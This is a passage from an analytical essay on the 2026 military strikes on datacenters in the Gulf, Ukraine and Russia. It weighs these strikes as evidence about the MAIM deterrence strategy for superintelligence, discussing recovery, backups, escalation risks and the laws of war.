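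In September, six months after the strikes, Amazon concluded that it could not restore data held only at two of the three sites. By then, most of its customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

The threat also seems to have affected plans for new construction. Iran has explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, a campus originally envisioned at ten square miles (26 square kilometres), and the project is reportedly under review. In October Iran's security chief warned that datacenters and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed. The apparent effect on construction is the closest the year's events came to deterrence. But investors who are afraid to build in the Gulf can build in Europe, while MAIM would have to make a state give up trying to build superintelligence before its rivals.

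### Ukrainian datacenters

Russia began a series of attacks on Ukrainian datacenters in late September. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes data centers again with Kyiv facing internet outages* reports damage to equipment at three companies, CityHost, MiroHost and CRAZY Network, after the night of 23 September. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026) describes two more strikes that week. On 25 September Russian forces damaged a datacenter belonging to the telecommunications company Datagroup, which kept all its services running from backup sites. The next day they hit a Cosmonova datacenter, which had to shut down, and several television channels went off the air. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* reports that 100,000 households had their internet disrupted.

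Both of these datacenters were in office buildings. The attack of 25 September, in Kyiv's Solomianskyi district, killed at least three people and injured seven. Two days later Russian forces hit another datacenter in the city twice, injuring three people, two of them children, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes facility twice, injuring 3 including 2 children*. These casualties support the advice in *Superintelligence Strategy* to build large sites far from cities, though a company that serves local customers has good reasons to stay near those customers.

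Prime Minister Serhiy Koretskyi responded that all infrastructure would remain at risk until the war ended. His government discussed how to protect datacenters and keep mobile networks running. The attacks continued. On 19 October a ballistic missile destroyed the equipment at a Datagroup site, which the company said it could not restore, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center*.

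### The attacks on Yandex

Ukraine struck datacenters belonging to Yandex about two weeks after the first Russian strikes. Yandex is Russia's largest technology company and runs a search engine, maps, taxis, email, payments and a cloud service. Kyiv called the attacks retaliation. Benson (2026) notes in *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* that Ukraine had been attacking infrastructure vital to Russian businesses for months but had not previously attacked their datacenters as part of that campaign.

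Early on 8 October, drones set fire to Yandex's datacenter in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, and it shut down completely. Antoniuk (2026), in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*, cites the monitoring group NetBlocks, which saw connectivity on Yandex's network fall to about 70% of normal. Yandex announced a strike on its Kaluga site on 9 October, and on 11 October a third attack shut down its datacenter in Vladimir. In four days, the company had lost all or part of three of its six datacenters.

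The Kaluga site was the most powerful of them. The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026) reports a design capacity of 63 MW and more than 3,800 racks. That is about 17 kilowatts per rack, compared with more than 100 for Nvidia's standard AI rack, so Yandex probably designed most of the building for ordinary cloud work. Construction began in 2022, and the first phase opened in December 2023. By October 2024 the site had a 49 MW grid connection. The strike disabled several modules but not the whole datacenter. Even at design capacity, Kaluga would draw about a twentieth as much power as Colossus 2's computing hardware.

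Yandex had blurred the Sasovo and Kaluga sites on its own online maps, but this could hide very little. The company had published its plans for Kaluga, the city had recorded the site's opening, and the grid operator had announced its connection to the grid.

### The supercomputers that survived

Some early reports treated the attacks as a setback for Russian AI, since the three datacenters housed all of the supercomputers Yandex uses to train language models. The Council on Foreign Relations article of 16 October predicted a setback because the machines use Nvidia's A100 chips, which Russia would struggle to replace under export controls. Ten days later, Yandex said that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to safer locations. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the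 supercomputers would resume training models once they were running again.

Yandex has an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is telling the truth, Ukraine hit every building that held one of the three supercomputers without hitting the machines themselves. An attacker trying to stop AI training would need to know which hall contained the chips and to check afterwards whether they still worked, which satellite images of a burnt roof would not show.

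These are also small machines by current standards. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) gives their combined speed as 50.36 petaflops (millions of billions of operations per second). If this is the 64-bit speed by which the Top500 ranks supercomputers, they contain between 2,600 and 4,000 A100s, or roughly 1,000 H100e. They would need about 40 years to do the computation used to train Grok 4.

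Their small size probably helped Yandex move them in under three weeks. The owner of a gigawatt site would have far more racks to move and would struggle to find another building with enough power and cooling. But a government with time to prepare might save some of its chips between strikes.

### Restoring services and replacing equipment

The table shows what is known about recovery at the main sites.

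| Date in 2026 | Site | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Amazon, two sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain | Structural damage, loss of power, water damage | In September Amazon gave up on data held only at two of the sites |
| 25 September | Datagroup, Kyiv | Partial | Services continued from backup sites |
| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire, complete shutdown | Key functions of all Yandex services back by 29 October |
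| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules disabled | As above |
| 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown | As above |
| 19 October | Datagroup | All equipment destroyed | Owner considers restoration impossible |

Yandex restored its services much faster than it could repair its buildings. Some consumer services, including search, maps and email, were returning by 10 October. The cloud service was still in emergency mode two days later, and taxi drivers had trouble withdrawing their earnings. Yandex arranged for three competitors to take over some of its customers' work. On 29 October, three weeks after the first strike, Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026) reported that the key functions of every service were working again.

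Replacing the equipment will take longer. A source in the Russian computing industry told the newspaper Kommersant that deliveries could take up to six months, and other companies thought it almost impossible to buy large numbers of servers before the end of the year. Experts cited in Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) expected restoration to take months or years. By then drones had also hit a site owned by Sber, Russia's largest bank, and one belonging to the social network VKontakte.

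Yandex admitted in November that it could not restore 2.84% of its cloud customers' data, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026), which estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes. Customers who had used the company's backup tools lost nothing. By 2 December, Yandex had restored access to 99.99% of the files on its consumer storage service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

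For MAIM, the experience with backups may matter more than the burnt buildings. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up 405 gigabytes, about four millionths of the data that Yandex's customers lost, so an AI company can easily keep copies in several places. The strike would cost it computing time. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a project that loses six months falls behind its rivals by a factor of

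5^0.5 ≈ 2.2

in training compute. That could decide a close race. It would not prevent anyone from building superintelligence, and the attacker would have to strike again or use the six months to negotiate.

As with Yudkowsky's airstrike, the delay would be longer for a country that could not easily get new chips, such as Russia.

### Known buildings and wars already under way

The attacks strongly support one claim in *Superintelligence Strategy*, that a state cannot easily defend large datacenters above ground. Hendrycks and colleagues were considering hypersonic missiles, but drones were enough to shut down two Yandex sites completely, even though Russia had strong reason to improve its air defences after years of war. The Council on Foreign Relations article adds that datacenters are large, cannot move, and depend on connected systems.

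However, nobody had to search for these commercial datacenters, which had paying customers and, in most cases, known addresses. The attackers also had no deadline, because a cloud service is worth attacking at any time, whereas a strike on a training run has to come before the run ends. The events of 2026 therefore provide little evidence about whether governments could find a secret project in time.

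The strikes also provide little evidence about escalation, because Iran, Russia and Ukraine were all already at war when they attacked. Russia, which has nuclear weapons, kept fighting with conventional ones after Ukraine bombed datacenters there. That is somewhat reassuring, but Ukraine had been striking targets inside Russia long before October, and neither country had to decide whether a datacenter was worth starting a war over. China or the United States would have to make that decision before a first strike on a datacenter in the other's territory.

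Russia attacked datacenters although its own were within reach of Ukrainian drones, and Ukraine attacked datacenters in return although it had more to lose in Kyiv. This suggests that a state whose AI project had been struck would soon look for a similar target on the other side, though it is not a direct test of MAIM, which is meant to deter a bid for AI dominance rather than attacks on buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that agreed steps of escalation would limit such exchanges, but Russia and Ukraine had no such agreement and little reason to want one.

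The attacks could make MAIM harder to operate. Yandex has opened new cloud zones at secret locations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*, and other Russian companies are buying equipment to protect their sites from drones. In November, Rajic (2026) called on policymakers to consider physical protection for datacenters more generally in *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*. These precautions are sensible for an ordinary cloud company, but they give every owner an innocent reason to hide or fortify a datacenter, while MAIM requires rivals to keep their datacenters visible to one another and exposed to attack. An analyst who finds an unlisted site will have more trouble deciding whether it houses a secret AI project or belongs to a cautious cloud company.

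### Legality

The laws of war allow an attack on a building only if it is a military objective. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, the building's use or intended use must make an "effective contribution to military action", and destroying it must bring a definite military advantage. Attackers must do everything feasible to check the target beforehand, and must call off the attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

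Russia justified its strikes in these terms, with its Defence Ministry saying on 26 September that Ukrainian datacenters processed and transmitted intelligence for the armed forces. The ministry undermined its own case the next day by posting a picture of a drone with the words "Digital detox" and "Mandatory!". The joke suggests that cutting civilians off from the internet was part of the purpose, which would not count as a military advantage. On 30 September the ministry claimed to have hit another site that served the Ukrainian armed forces, belonging to the company De Novo, the state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026).

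Nhamo points out that Russia gave no evidence, and that datacenters suit this kind of argument unusually well. One building can serve a bank, a ministry and an army's supply unit at once. In practice, he argues, the attacker never has to prove which work justified the strike, and the defender cannot prove that the work was harmless. The duty to check targets should reduce this problem, but outsiders rarely see what the attacker knew.

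Ukraine cannot justify its strikes on Yandex as retaliation, because the Protocol forbids reprisals against civilian property. It would have to show that Yandex's sites helped the Russian military. It is unclear whether the drones at Sasovo were aimed at the datacenter or at the machine-tool plant around it, which might be easier to defend as a lawful target. But two more strikes on Yandex within days make it unlikely that the datacenter was hit by accident. The Gulf attacks also raise the question of whether Iran had any right to use force on the territory of the UAE and Bahrain.

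O'Brien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, expects states to regard datacenters as legitimate strategic targets from now on, and to attack them even in conflicts short of war. He may well be right about what governments will do, but the attacks may still be illegal, especially in peacetime, when an attacker needs a right to use force before the laws of war become the main obstacle.

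A physical attack under MAIM would face much the same obstacle as Yudkowsky's airstrike. If a war had already begun, a datacenter training a model for the enemy's armed forces could qualify as a military objective because of its intended use. It would be much harder to justify attacking a commercial laboratory only out of fear that it might lose control of its AI, since that danger contributes nothing to anyone's military action.
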